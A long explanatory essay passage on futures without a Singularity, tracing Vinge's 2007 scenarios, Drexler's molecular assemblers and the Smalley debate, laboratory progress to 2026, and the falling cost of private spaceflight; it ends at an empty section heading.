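On 15 February 2007 Vinge spoke in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, where Sterling had mocked the Singularity three years earlier. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. But he argued that if nobody can see past it, plans for the next few centuries are useful only if it doesn't happen, so a future without it deserved attention even if it was unlikely.

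As in his 2003 notes, Vinge saw software as the weak point. He described how the trouble would spread:

1. Programmers go on building software by ordinary engineering, and the biggest projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them.
2. Attempts at full automation end in disaster. Human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in an automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once.
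3. Customers stop paying for faster hardware that nobody can exploit. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would allow more progress.
4. Research on materials stagnates too, partly for lack of new computers.
5. Strong AI never arrives. Neither do technologies that need "something like AI for their greatest success", such as general assemblers.

Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was. In this scenario Kurzweil's feedback loop runs in reverse, with falling demand slowing the improvement of computers. An exponential trend could therefore end long before it reached a physical limit, though nothing in Kurzweil's charts suggested this. So far, demand for AI has instead pushed spending on hardware to record levels.

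### Three futures without a Singularity

Vinge plotted population against the most powerful energy source people could build, with no axis for time, to show the whole human era at once. According to the foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), the curve starts with fewer than a hundred thousand people and 0.3 kilowatts. By 2007 it has reached power stations of 13 gigawatts, about forty million times as much. The Black Death barely changes the curve. Vinge then drew three ways the curve might continue, all assuming that nobody invents faster-than-light travel.

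In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives states back to mutually assured destruction, in which each deters nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Deterrence fails one "bad afternoon", and the survivors slowly die out. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when states could have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any political cause.

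In "The Golden Age", the optimistic case, population settles peacefully at around three billion, education and the internet make people wiser, and everyone lives well. This scenario resembles Stent's vision of the end of progress. Vinge wanted more research into longer life because people who may still be alive in five hundred years have a personal reason to look after such a future. This is a better argument for long life than Reynolds's, since it doesn't depend on who gains power over whom.

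Vinge thought "The Wheel of Time" was the most probable. In it, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, and the most valuable people are archaeologists and those who can salvage old software. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep such collapses would be or how long they would last, except that the worst could kill everyone. He expected them because he thought huge disasters happen sooner or later, however well people plan. That is hard to deny over his timescale. Even if the yearly risk were one in a thousand, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be 37 percent over a thousand years and about one in 22,000 over ten thousand.

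### Settlements as insurance

In response to these dangers, Vinge proposed building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. The settlements might survive a disaster on Earth, and over centuries many separate societies could compare their histories by radio to learn which risks are deadly. Humanity cannot make that comparison now because it has only one civilisation to observe. Doctors learned about the risks of different ways of living by comparing many people in the Framingham study, which has followed the health of people in a Massachusetts town since 1948. Vinge urged people to reject any large programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

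He answered several objections. Some people said the stars were too far away, and he replied that slow ships would be enough over tens of thousands of years. He took more seriously the worry that cheap access to space is close to being a weapon of mass destruction, but hoped the short-term danger would be small compared with the long-term gain in safety.

A space settlement provides insurance only against disasters that do not strike both it and Earth. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of destruction in a century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. If half of each risk comes from a threat that would destroy both, the chance is more than 5 percent. A nuclear war on Earth would probably spare a settlement in the asteroid belt, but a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. Vinge said he was not proposing settlements as a way to evade the Singularity.

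The settlement would also have to survive without supplies from Earth. A small population would need to make its own medicines, machinery and computer chips, which on Earth takes the work of many millions of people. Assemblers or strong AI would make this much easier, but the Age of Failed Dreams has neither, so the settlement would be hardest to establish in the future for which Vinge recommended it as insurance.

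### How the three breaks might be related

Reynolds, Vinge and other writers of the period connected the breaks in different ways. Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, has since connected them in another way.

| Relation | Who proposed it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each break can come without the others | Reynolds in 2006, by implication | One keeps stalling for lack of another |
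| AI makes general assemblers possible | Vinge in 2007 | Assemblers arrive without anything like strong AI |
| Nanotechnology lets people merge with AI | Kurzweil in 2005 | People merge with AI by other means |
| AI protects people from nanotechnology | Yudkowsky in 2000 | Other defences prove sufficient |
| Space settlements insure people if AI fails to arrive | Vinge in 2007 | Settlements cannot survive alone |
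| Space gives AI cheaper computing | Musk in 2026 | Computing on Earth stays cheaper |

How the breaks are related determines how much one failure counts against the other forecasts. If they are independent, as Reynolds's parallel chapters suggest, a lack of assemblers is no evidence for or against strong AI. If assemblers need strong AI, their absence in 2026 is only weak evidence against them, whatever chemists conclude about their feasibility. But this makes the forecast harder to test, because its supporters can keep postponing the date for assemblers as long as there is no strong AI.

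Kurzweil tightened the connection by including intelligent nanorobots, "deeply integrated in our bodies", in his definition of the Singularity, so superhuman machines alone would not be enough. If Vinge was right that assemblers depend on AI, Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology would have been much easier to win, since the most dangerous assemblers could not arrive long before the AI.

Musk's proposal makes spaceflight a means to AI, the reverse of the usual relationship. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. *Elon Musk talks about plans to build catapult to launch from moon* (2026) quotes his estimate that space would be the cheapest place to run AI computing "within two to three years". He also wanted a factory on the Moon to build AI satellites and a giant catapult to launch them, much like the one O'Neill had proposed in the 1970s to supply his space colonies. The attraction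 is solar power, since data centres on Earth are running short of electricity. Goldman (2026), in *AI is running out of power*, considered data centres in space feasible but expected them to take decades to relieve the shortage. Even if she is right, the delay would make computing more expensive but would not rule out strong AI, because developers can keep building on Earth.

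## Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler expected molecular assemblers to transform the world within "ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. Nobody has built one as of December 2026.

### Controlling where molecules react

Chemists usually mix ingredients in a liquid, where molecules collide at random. They can choose the ingredients and the temperature, but not which molecules meet or at what angle. If a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, they can seldom replace only one particular atom. Drexler wanted a programmable arm to bring the new molecule to the right place, so that the reaction could happen only there. He later called this mechanosynthesis.

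His main evidence came from living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify. It is a programmable machine about 25 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the laws of nature clearly allow such machines. Drexler expected engineers to get from there to assemblers in three stages:

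1. They design new proteins that fold into predictable shapes, and use them as machine parts.
2. The protein machines build stronger machines from materials such as ceramic, metal and diamond.
3. These machines bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including copies of themselves.

He also used cells to answer the objection that heat would shake such small machines too much. The machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because it checks the copy and corrects mistakes.

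In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, Drexler worked out detailed designs. According to a summary of its main figures by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, devices would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, and each would carry out more than a million operations per second. Together they would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), describe the book's smallest assembler as having about a hundred moving parts and 20 million atoms, and as able to tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At that rate, if each atom takes one operation, about four copies in five would be perfect. With one error in a million operations, a copy would contain twenty errors on average, and almost none would be perfect. Drexler calculated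 that a stiff arm 100 nanometres long could make as few as one error in a million billion operations.

Drexler calculated that a flat sheet of assemblers, each adding a million atoms per second, would take over a year to build a slab one metre thick, and that much faster arms might overheat. For large objects, he therefore proposed that tiny machines make small blocks, larger machines join the blocks, and still larger machines join the results. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that if every part consists of a thousand smaller parts, only ten levels of assembly separate molecules from a car.

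Cells show that programmable molecular machines can exist in water, but not that anyone can build dry, rigid ones out of diamond, or that such machines could make as many things as Drexler expected. In 1986 he wrote that assemblers would build almost anything the laws of nature allow. He later told Open Philanthropy that his proposal did not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

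### The arithmetic of replication

A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. An assembler placing a million atoms per second would take about as long to build a fly as the time since the early dinosaurs lived. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build more assemblers first.

He estimated that a complete replicator, with its arms, instruction tape and small computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. If every copy also copied itself, ten hours would allow 36 doublings:

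2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion replicators

The self-copying assemblers would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days if they had enough chemicals, but they would run out first. Bacteria double about as fast under good conditions, and they have not outweighed the Earth in billions of years. The calculation describes only the early part of an S-curve and leaves out the energy, raw materials and waste heat that determine where growth stops. The early part is still enough for a factory, because a few dozen doublings would turn one microscopic machine into tons of them, which the owner could then reprogram to make something else.

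### Why assemblers would be a break of their own

Drexler compared the effect of assemblers and related machines with the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons "all rolled up in one massive breakthrough". As an example, he described a rocket engine growing in a vat of assemblers. The engine would take less than a day and almost no human labour to make, and would weigh over 90 percent less than a metal one.

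This break would not require superhuman intelligence. Hanson's argument about machine workers applies here too, because an economy can grow very fast if its factories can reproduce themselves. A factory that made its own weight in products every three hours could double eight times a day as long as it had enough materials, energy and cooling. Drexler also gave a reason to expect a sudden jump in addition to fast growth. Engineers can design products before anyone has the machines to make them, so many designs could be ready when the first assemblers arrived.

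Drexler expected the acceleration to end, with many fields rapidly reaching the limits set by natural law and stopping on a "lofty plateau". He believed people could predict a good deal about the world after assemblers, because those limits are known in advance. Vinge also expected a plateau, but a much lower one unless superhuman minds did the designing.

### Joy's essay

The same arithmetic alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that his worries began in 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Joy had liked *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists had since persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy then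 reread Drexler and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (Kurzweil's GNR) because all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons need. A disaster might also happen by accident. Drexler had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that came to be called "grey goo".

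Drexler had proposed protecting the biosphere with a kind of immune system made of nanomachines. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the 1972 international convention. He admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, since companies would be developing the same technologies for ordinary products.

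Joy's argument for the date was weak. Progress in molecular electronics was little evidence that assemblers were near, because a molecular circuit is something an assembler might build, not a machine that builds things. Molecular electronics also didn't become the lucrative industry he expected within the decade. His precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. However, his point that replication makes small groups more dangerous doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because it also applies to engineered viruses, which can already copy themselves inside a host.

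Even if assemblers work, it is doubtful that grey goo would spread as fast as Drexler described. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that replicators slow enough to avoid an obvious burst of heat would need about twenty months to consume the biosphere. That would still be a catastrophe, but people would have far more time to respond than Drexler's few days.

### Factories without free-living replicators

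By 2004 Drexler regarded grey goo as "an obsolete distraction". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said researchers had begun to abandon designs for small self-replicating machines more than ten years earlier. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that a fixed factory would be simpler and more efficient. A factory doesn't need to find its own food and energy or carry all its own equipment, as a replicator in the wild would, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the hard work of adding these abilities. He wished he had described desktop factories sooner, so that people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet instead of swarms of "nanobugs".

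The change removes most of the danger of an accident but still allows exponential growth, because one factory could make the parts of another and output could double with each round. Drexler accepted that runaway replicators are physically possible, and he considered deliberate misuse the main danger. His argument about incentives does not apply to someone who wants to build a weapon.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

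The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology. He was already raising his two main objections in 1997, in an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He made them widely known in September 2001 with Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which asked when tiny robots would arrive and answered "never".

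In passages that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, Smalley argued that a chemical bond is sensitive to the exact positions of all the atoms nearby. To control a reaction, a robot would therefore have to control every one of those atoms, with a separate arm for each. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit in the space where the reaction takes place, which is about one nanometre wide. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm could not release it in the right place.

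Drexler replied in an open letter, accusing Smalley of attacking a proposal nobody had made. The letter became the first part of an exchange that *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced to readers of *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler argued that assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours, so the assemblers would not need fingers to hold individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise reactions without such fingers.

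Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle supported this reply by pointing out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tip moves the other. They cited a 1999 experiment in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two together. The "fat fingers" objection is therefore not a general proof that assemblers are impossible, but a single reaction near absolute zero doesn't show that millions of different steps would work reliably.

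Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he asked, where would the enzymes come from, and how would the machine keep them working? He said that enzymes need water and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together in a vacuum or another controlled environment. Keeping unwanted molecules apart would prevent most side reactions, and chemical groups attached near the reaction site would aid the reaction in place of water or an enzyme. He referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*. According to KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), he added after the exchange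 that many enzymes do work outside water, as the chemist Alexander Klibanov had been showing since 1984. This corrects a factual error by Smalley, but enzymes are usually much less active in other liquids, and cells still have to make them in water.

In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but usually not the one the chemist wants. He thought the reactions that would work reliably by mechanical control alone made up "a very, very short list". He ended by saying Drexler and his supporters had "scared our children", after many local pupils had written essays about their fear of self-replicating robots.

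Smalley's final chemical argument was much better than his earlier one about fingers, but he did not show that the list of usable reactions was short. Drexler's machine would need reactions that could build every one of its own parts, and nobody had demonstrated such a set. Freitas and Merkle argued that one workable design would prove feasibility, while a proof of impossibility would have to exclude every design. They were right, but a design on paper is workable only if its calculations are correct, and chemists could test few of those calculations. The question was still open when Smalley died in 2005.

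### The National Research Council's review

Two days after the exchange appeared, a new American law on nanotechnology called for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules with matching shapes drift together and form a structure without guidance. The study committee decided to consider Drexler's more ambitious kind of manufacturing as well, and held a workshop with outside experts in February 2005.

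The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, and already did. Complex products were harder to make because errors add up. If one joint in a thousand is faulty, 37 percent of products with a thousand joints will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 products with ten thousand joints will be. Manufacturers therefore need ways to find and correct errors, which simple self-assembly lacks.

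The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that experiments had not demonstrated many of his main ideas. Calculations could show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to build it, which might require "tools that do not yet exist". Nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems. The committee recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory with experiments.

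The review compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and with designs for space elevators, which would carry loads to orbit along a cable. Both had sound theory behind them, but rockets reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has a material strong enough for the elevator. The comparison fits the evidence of 2006 well. It supported neither Smalley's view that assemblers would never work nor the early dates that Joy and Freitas predicted for them.

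### What laboratories can do in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made progress along several of the routes Drexler described. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* calls progress in the three decades after 1992 "mixed".

Scanning probes move a very sharp tip across a surface and can shift single atoms. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues used one at room temperature to write the letters "Si" with twelve silicon atoms in a layer of tin. This took an hour and a half, or seven and a half minutes per atom. One of Drexler's arms would complete 450 million operations in seven and a half minutes.

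Accuracy has improved more than speed. To put phosphorus atoms into silicon, researchers use the tip to remove hydrogen atoms from the surface, then let a phosphorus compound react with the exposed spots. In 2021 Jeffrey Ivie and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that a common version of the method put an atom in a given spot only 63 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting twenty in a row is about one in ten thousand. A year later Jonathan Wyrick and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a smaller spot and adjusted the molecules with the tip. They succeeded in all twelve attempts, though twelve are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five. In 2025 the company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a small quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms in silicon.

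These devices are useful, but their atoms lie in a nearly flat pattern and the chemistry covers only a few elements. The machine that places the atoms fills part of a room. An assembler would have to build solid, moving parts for something its own size, fast enough to make the products affordable.

Strands of DNA with matching sequences stick together, so researchers can design strands that fold into plates, hinges and arms. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz built a hinge that could change the average distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres. But DNA is flexible, so the distance also fluctuated by about 0.5 nanometres, while Drexler wanted a precision of 0.1 nanometres. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger and colleagues made a 25-nanometre arm that electric fields could swing to a new position within milliseconds.

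DNA structures can replicate in a limited sense. In 2017 Xiaojin He and colleagues reported DNA tiles that copied a pattern more than seven million times over 24 cycles of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light. The growth was exponential, much as in Drexler's calculation, but the researchers supplied finished tiles and ran every cycle. The tiles could not make new tiles from simple chemicals, which is the hard part of building a replicator.

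**AI-designed proteins.** In 1986, biochemists could neither predict how a long protein would fold nor design a large one from scratch. They can now do both, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. In 2025, Dina Listov and colleagues used only computation to design an enzyme that carried out 30 reactions per second, a rate comparable with that of many natural enzymes. The enzyme breaks open a ring of atoms, a standard test reaction, and doesn't build anything. Even a simple assembler would need many such enzymes, a way to read instructions and a way to move the product between enzymes.

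| Route | Result | Drexler's figure | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning probes | 7.5 minutes per atom | A millionth of a second per operation | Solid moving parts, small tools |
| DNA machines | Position fluctuates by 0.5 nm | About 0.1 nm | Stiffness, control of most reactions |
| Designed enzymes | 30 reactions per second | A million per second | Programmable choice of where to react |

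The gap is much wider than it appears in the table, because an assembler would need speed, stiffness and programmability in the same machine. The closest thing to one is still the ribosome, which evolved naturally. Drexler's first stage, protein design, is now well advanced, but his second has hardly started, since no protein machine builds rigid parts for a better machine.

The shorter forecasts have therefore failed. Joy's twenty years ended in 2020. Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first assembler would arrive between 2015 and 2019. Simple replicating machines had taken 45 years to become automatic, so they added 45 years to the date of early experiments on assembling living amoebas. There was no reason for the two intervals to be equal. Kurzweil's forecast for the 2020s now looks very unlikely to come true. Drexler's original range has ten years left.

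### Would strong AI deliver assemblers quickly?

Vinge thought general assemblers would need something like AI, and Drexler expected AI to speed up the work enormously. Drexler imagined a computer that thinks a million times faster than an engineer and completes a year of design work every ten seconds. He argued that experiments would slow the computer down less than one might think, because assemblers make objects so precisely that engineers can calculate how the objects will behave. When experiments were necessary, assemblers could build the equipment in minutes and run a million tests at once.

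Progress might be very fast after the first molecular assembler exists, because assemblers could build the equipment for further work. This doesn't explain how an AI would get the first one quickly. The AI would have to use the laboratories people already have, or improve them first.

The case for using AI to design an assembler is strong because much of the work is calculation. Designers must find reactions that work, choose shapes for thousands of parts and check that the parts fit together. AI has already reduced the number of failed experiments in protein design. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues tested BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 percent of the designs worked, depending on the target, with an average of 46 percent. Earlier methods often required researchers to test thousands of candidates. With BindCraft, researchers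 still had to make the proteins to find out which designs failed.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up. A scanning probe needs an extremely clean surface in a vacuum, often at very low temperatures, and the shape of its tip can change without warning. In 2022 I-Ju Chen and colleagues trained an AI program to move silver atoms across a surface and adapt to changes in the tip. More intelligent software could also run many instruments at once, but someone has to build the instruments, and the AI has to wait for the first results before planning the next tests.

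If building an assembler would take people twenty years of design followed by twenty years of experiments, an AI that made design instantaneous would still need twenty years. If it also made nine out of ten experiments unnecessary, it would need two years. The estimate depends almost entirely on the share of experiments an AI could eliminate, which nobody knows. Drexler's route also requires several generations of tools, and someone must make and test each one before it can build the next. Ord's equations describe this generation time, which better thinking shortens only where thinking causes the delay.

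If assemblers are possible, strong AI would probably bring them decades closer. But to develop nanotechnology within days, as Yudkowsky expected in 2000, an AI would have to predict unfamiliar chemistry so accurately that its first machines nearly always worked. If Smalley was right that only a few reactions are reliable, greater intelligence could not make the others work, though it might find another way to make some of the same products.

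## Private spaceflight

Private spaceflight, unlike assemblers, now exists in part. In the early 2000s its supporters expected companies to take over from state agencies, make orbit much cheaper to reach and sell thousands of people a trip to space. Companies now launch most of the mass that goes into orbit, for less money than in 2007, but very few people have made the trip.

### The Ansari X Prize

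On 4 October 2004 a small rocket plane, SpaceShipOne, won the $10 million Ansari X Prize. According to a NASA announcement, *SpaceShipOne Wins X-Prize* (2004), the winner had to build a ship with private money, fly three people or the equivalent weight to 100 kilometres, return safely, and repeat the flight with the same ship within two weeks. Between flights the team could replace no more than a tenth of the ship's mass, excluding propellant. Burt Rutan designed SpaceShipOne, and Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who later argued with Kurzweil about the brain, paid for it.

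The pilot Mike Melvill had already reached 100 kilometres on 21 June, in the first privately funded human spaceflight. Astronomy's *SpaceShipOne* (2004) reports that he reached 103 kilometres on the first prize flight, on 29 September. Brian Binnie flew the second and reached 112 kilometres. Each pilot flew alone, with ballast in place of passengers. NASA's X-15 rocket plane had climbed to 108 kilometres in 1963, but now a private team had reached similar heights for roughly $30 million.

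SpaceShipOne made suborbital flights, which are far easier than orbital ones. Lifting a kilogram to 100 kilometres takes about 1 megajoule. To stay in orbit at 200 kilometres, that kilogram must also travel sideways at 7.8 kilometres per second, for a total of about 32 megajoules. The difference in propellant is similarly large, because a rocket must also lift the propellant it will burn later. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second needs about 0.6 kilograms of propellant per kilogram of ship to reach 100 kilometres, and about 13.5 kilograms to reach orbit. An orbital ship must then shed that energy as heat on the way down. The prize flights were therefore weak evidence that a company could reach orbit cheaply.

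### Forecasts for space tourism

Rutan next partnered with Richard Branson's Virgin Galactic, which aimed to sell $200,000 tickets on a fleet of larger ships within three years, according to AVweb's *SpaceShipOne, Ansari X Prize Winner* (2004). The Space Review noted that others at the time thought the flight was an interesting technical feat but a commercial dead end.

The most careful forecast came from the consulting firm Futron. In 2002 the polling company Zogby described the risks of a trip to space to 450 wealthy people and asked whether they would pay for one. Futron scaled up the answers to the world's rich, left out those who were unfit or only wanted to be among the first, and assumed the market would grow along an S-curve for forty years. Futron's *Suborbital Space Tourism Demand Revisited* (2006) put demand at just over 13,000 suborbital passengers in 2021. The 2002 study also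 forecast 60 orbital passengers in 2021, who would pay $300 million in total, according to AVweb's *…As Study Shows The Market Exists*.

Two companies made forecasts about space hotels. In 2004 the hotel owner Robert Bigelow, who was developing inflatable space stations, offered $50 million for a private American spacecraft that could take five people to orbit by January 2010. In 2007 the Barcelona company Galactic Suite announced plans to open an orbital hotel in 2012.

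| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Virgin Galactic flies tourists by about 2007 | 2004 | Its first private tourists flew in 2023 |
| 13,000 people a year want suborbital flights by 2021 | 2006 | About 14 paying travellers in 2021, including orbital ones |
| Suborbital tickets cost $50,000 by 2021 | 2006 | Up to $450,000 in 2021 and $750,000 in 2026 |
| 60 people a year pay about $5 million each for orbit by 2021 | 2002 | Fewer than ten, at up to about $55 million each |
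| A private craft takes five people to orbit by 2010 | 2004 | Nobody won the prize, and the first company-built craft carried a crew in 2020 |
| An orbital hotel opens in 2012 | 2007 | Nobody built it |

The figure of 14 travellers comes from New Space Economy, which counted 22 paying space tourists between 2001 and 2021, 64 percent of them in 2021. Fourteen is about a thousandth of Futron's number, but Futron forecast how many people would want to fly rather than the number who would get seats. Deloitte reports that about 700 people had reserved Virgin Galactic tickets at up to $450,000 by November 2021, so there was demand at high prices. Demand at $50,000 is untested because nobody has offered a flight at that price.

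Futron's demand forecast for 2021 also depended heavily on how long the market would take to mature. If it took 35 years instead of 40, demand rose above 20,000, and if it took 45, demand fell below 10,000. Futron made a larger mistake about supply, expecting flights to begin in 2008. An explosion during a ground test killed three of Rutan's workers in 2007, and Virgin Galactic's first ship broke up in flight in 2014, killing a pilot.

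Suborbital tourism has since stopped, at least for now, and the sceptics of 2004 have been closer to right about the business than its investors. Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin had taken 98 people past 100 kilometres by January 2026, when it paused its flights for at least two years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Space Tourism in 2026* (2026). Virgin Galactic retired its old ship in 2024. It has sold out its latest batch of $750,000 seats, according to Space Daily's *Space tourism briefly had two competing suborbital operators* (2026), but its next commercial flight is due early in the second quarter of 2027, according to David's *Virgin Galactic Moves Forward on Delta Class Suborbital Flights* (2026). The 2004 price of $200,000 is about $350,000 in today's money, so the real price has roughly doubled.

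### The price of reaching orbit

Vinge thought launch price was the main obstacle to everything people wanted to do in space, including the settlements he recommended as insurance. In 2007 he put it at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, about the same as in 1980. He argued that at this price people can afford to send very little, and what they send must be so light and reliable that it is very expensive to build. If launches were cheap, engineers could use heavier, ordinary parts and send replacements when they broke.

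Most of the money spent on a launch went to building a complicated machine for a single flight and paying the people who built and launched it. Energy was a small part of the high price. An orbiting kilogram has 32 megajoules of energy, or about 9 kilowatt-hours, which a household can buy for less than two dollars.

Earlier experts had expected launch costs to fall on their own. By 1969 the Saturn V Moon rocket could lift cargo for about $5,200 per kilogram in 2015 dollars, according to *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021), and forecasters in the 1970s expected $400 to $600 by the 1980s. Instead, costs stalled, and launches fell from an average of 123 a year in the 1970s to about 50 in 2004.

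Vinge proposed that governments or large companies promise a fixed amount of business to anyone who could reach a target price. NASA soon did something similar. From 2006 it shared the cost of developing new cargo rockets with companies, and in 2008 it ordered twelve deliveries to the International Space Station from Elon Musk's SpaceX for $1.6 billion. SpaceX did more than any other company to take spaceflight away from state agencies, but it depended on NASA as an early customer. It first launched its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010.

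SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flew 31 times in 2021 and more than 165 times in 2025, about half of the world's orbital launches that year. The company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says SpaceX has launched over 80 percent of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023.

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million, according to Live in the Future. The rocket can lift about 23 tonnes if SpaceX discards the whole rocket, but only about 17.5 tonnes if the booster, its large first stage, keeps enough propellant to land. A full load with a landing therefore costs about $4,200 per kilogram. Vinge's range is about $8,000 to $16,000 per kilogram in 2026 money, so the price has fallen by a factor of two to four, less than the factor of at least ten he had asked for.

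### How reuse lowers the cost

SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and flew one again in 2017. By March 2026 it had made about 650 orbital launches, more than 540 of them with a used booster. The saving comes from spreading the cost of one booster over many flights:

cost per launch = (B + (n − 1)R)/n + E

The cost of a Falcon 9 launch depends on the cost of building the booster, the number of flights it makes, the cost of refurbishing it between flights, and the cost of everything else, including the upper stage, which is still thrown away. SpaceX doesn't publish these costs, but suppose that building the booster costs $30 million, each refurbishment costs $1 million, and everything else costs $15 million per launch. If the booster flies once, the launch costs $45 million. Over ten flights, the average cost falls to about $19 million per launch, and over 34, about the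 most any booster had made by March 2026, it falls to about $17 million.

Most of the gain comes in the first ten flights, because E doesn't shrink. Reuse also reduces the load the rocket can carry. With these figures, the cost per kilogram falls from about $2,000 for a rocket SpaceX throws away to about $1,000 for one with a booster that has flown many times. To go much lower, SpaceX has to recover the upper stage too, which is the purpose of its much larger rocket, Starship.

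Reusing a spacecraft saves money only if preparing it for the next flight costs little. NASA's Space Shuttle was largely reusable, but thousands of people had to inspect and repair it after every flight, and the average cost per flight over the whole programme was more than a billion dollars. Frequent flights also lower the cost of each one, because a company has to pay for its launch pads and engineers however often it flies.

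### Cost to SpaceX, price to its customers

SpaceX has passed on only part of the saving from reuse to its customers. In 2016, before it had reused a booster, it listed a Falcon 9 launch at $62 million, about $85 million in today's money. Reuse has since become routine, but the real price has fallen by only about 13 percent.

The prospectus suggests where the rest went. SpaceX's Space segment, which sells launches and spacecraft services to outside customers, had revenue of $4.1 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $657 million. Without the $3 billion it spent developing Starship, the segment would have had an operating profit of about $2.3 billion, or 57 percent of its revenue. SpaceX's own satellite internet service, Starlink, benefits most from cheap launches. It used about three quarters of the Falcon 9 launches in 2025 and did not pay the list price for them.

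NASA's launch costs show a similar pattern. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes research by M. J. Kim on 88 uncrewed NASA missions launched between 1996 and 2024. The price per kilogram averaged $152,000 and rose by 2.8 percent a year after inflation, with no significant change after a new provider entered the market in 2016. Many of these missions were light probes bound for distant places, so they are a poor guide to the price of launching ordinary cargo, but the study shows that cheaper rockets do not automatically mean lower prices.

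A competitor could force prices down. Blue Origin's New Glenn is the most obvious candidate, but Washenko (2026) reports in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* that it will not fly again until 2027 after an explosion in 2026.

### A discontinuity or a steep trend?

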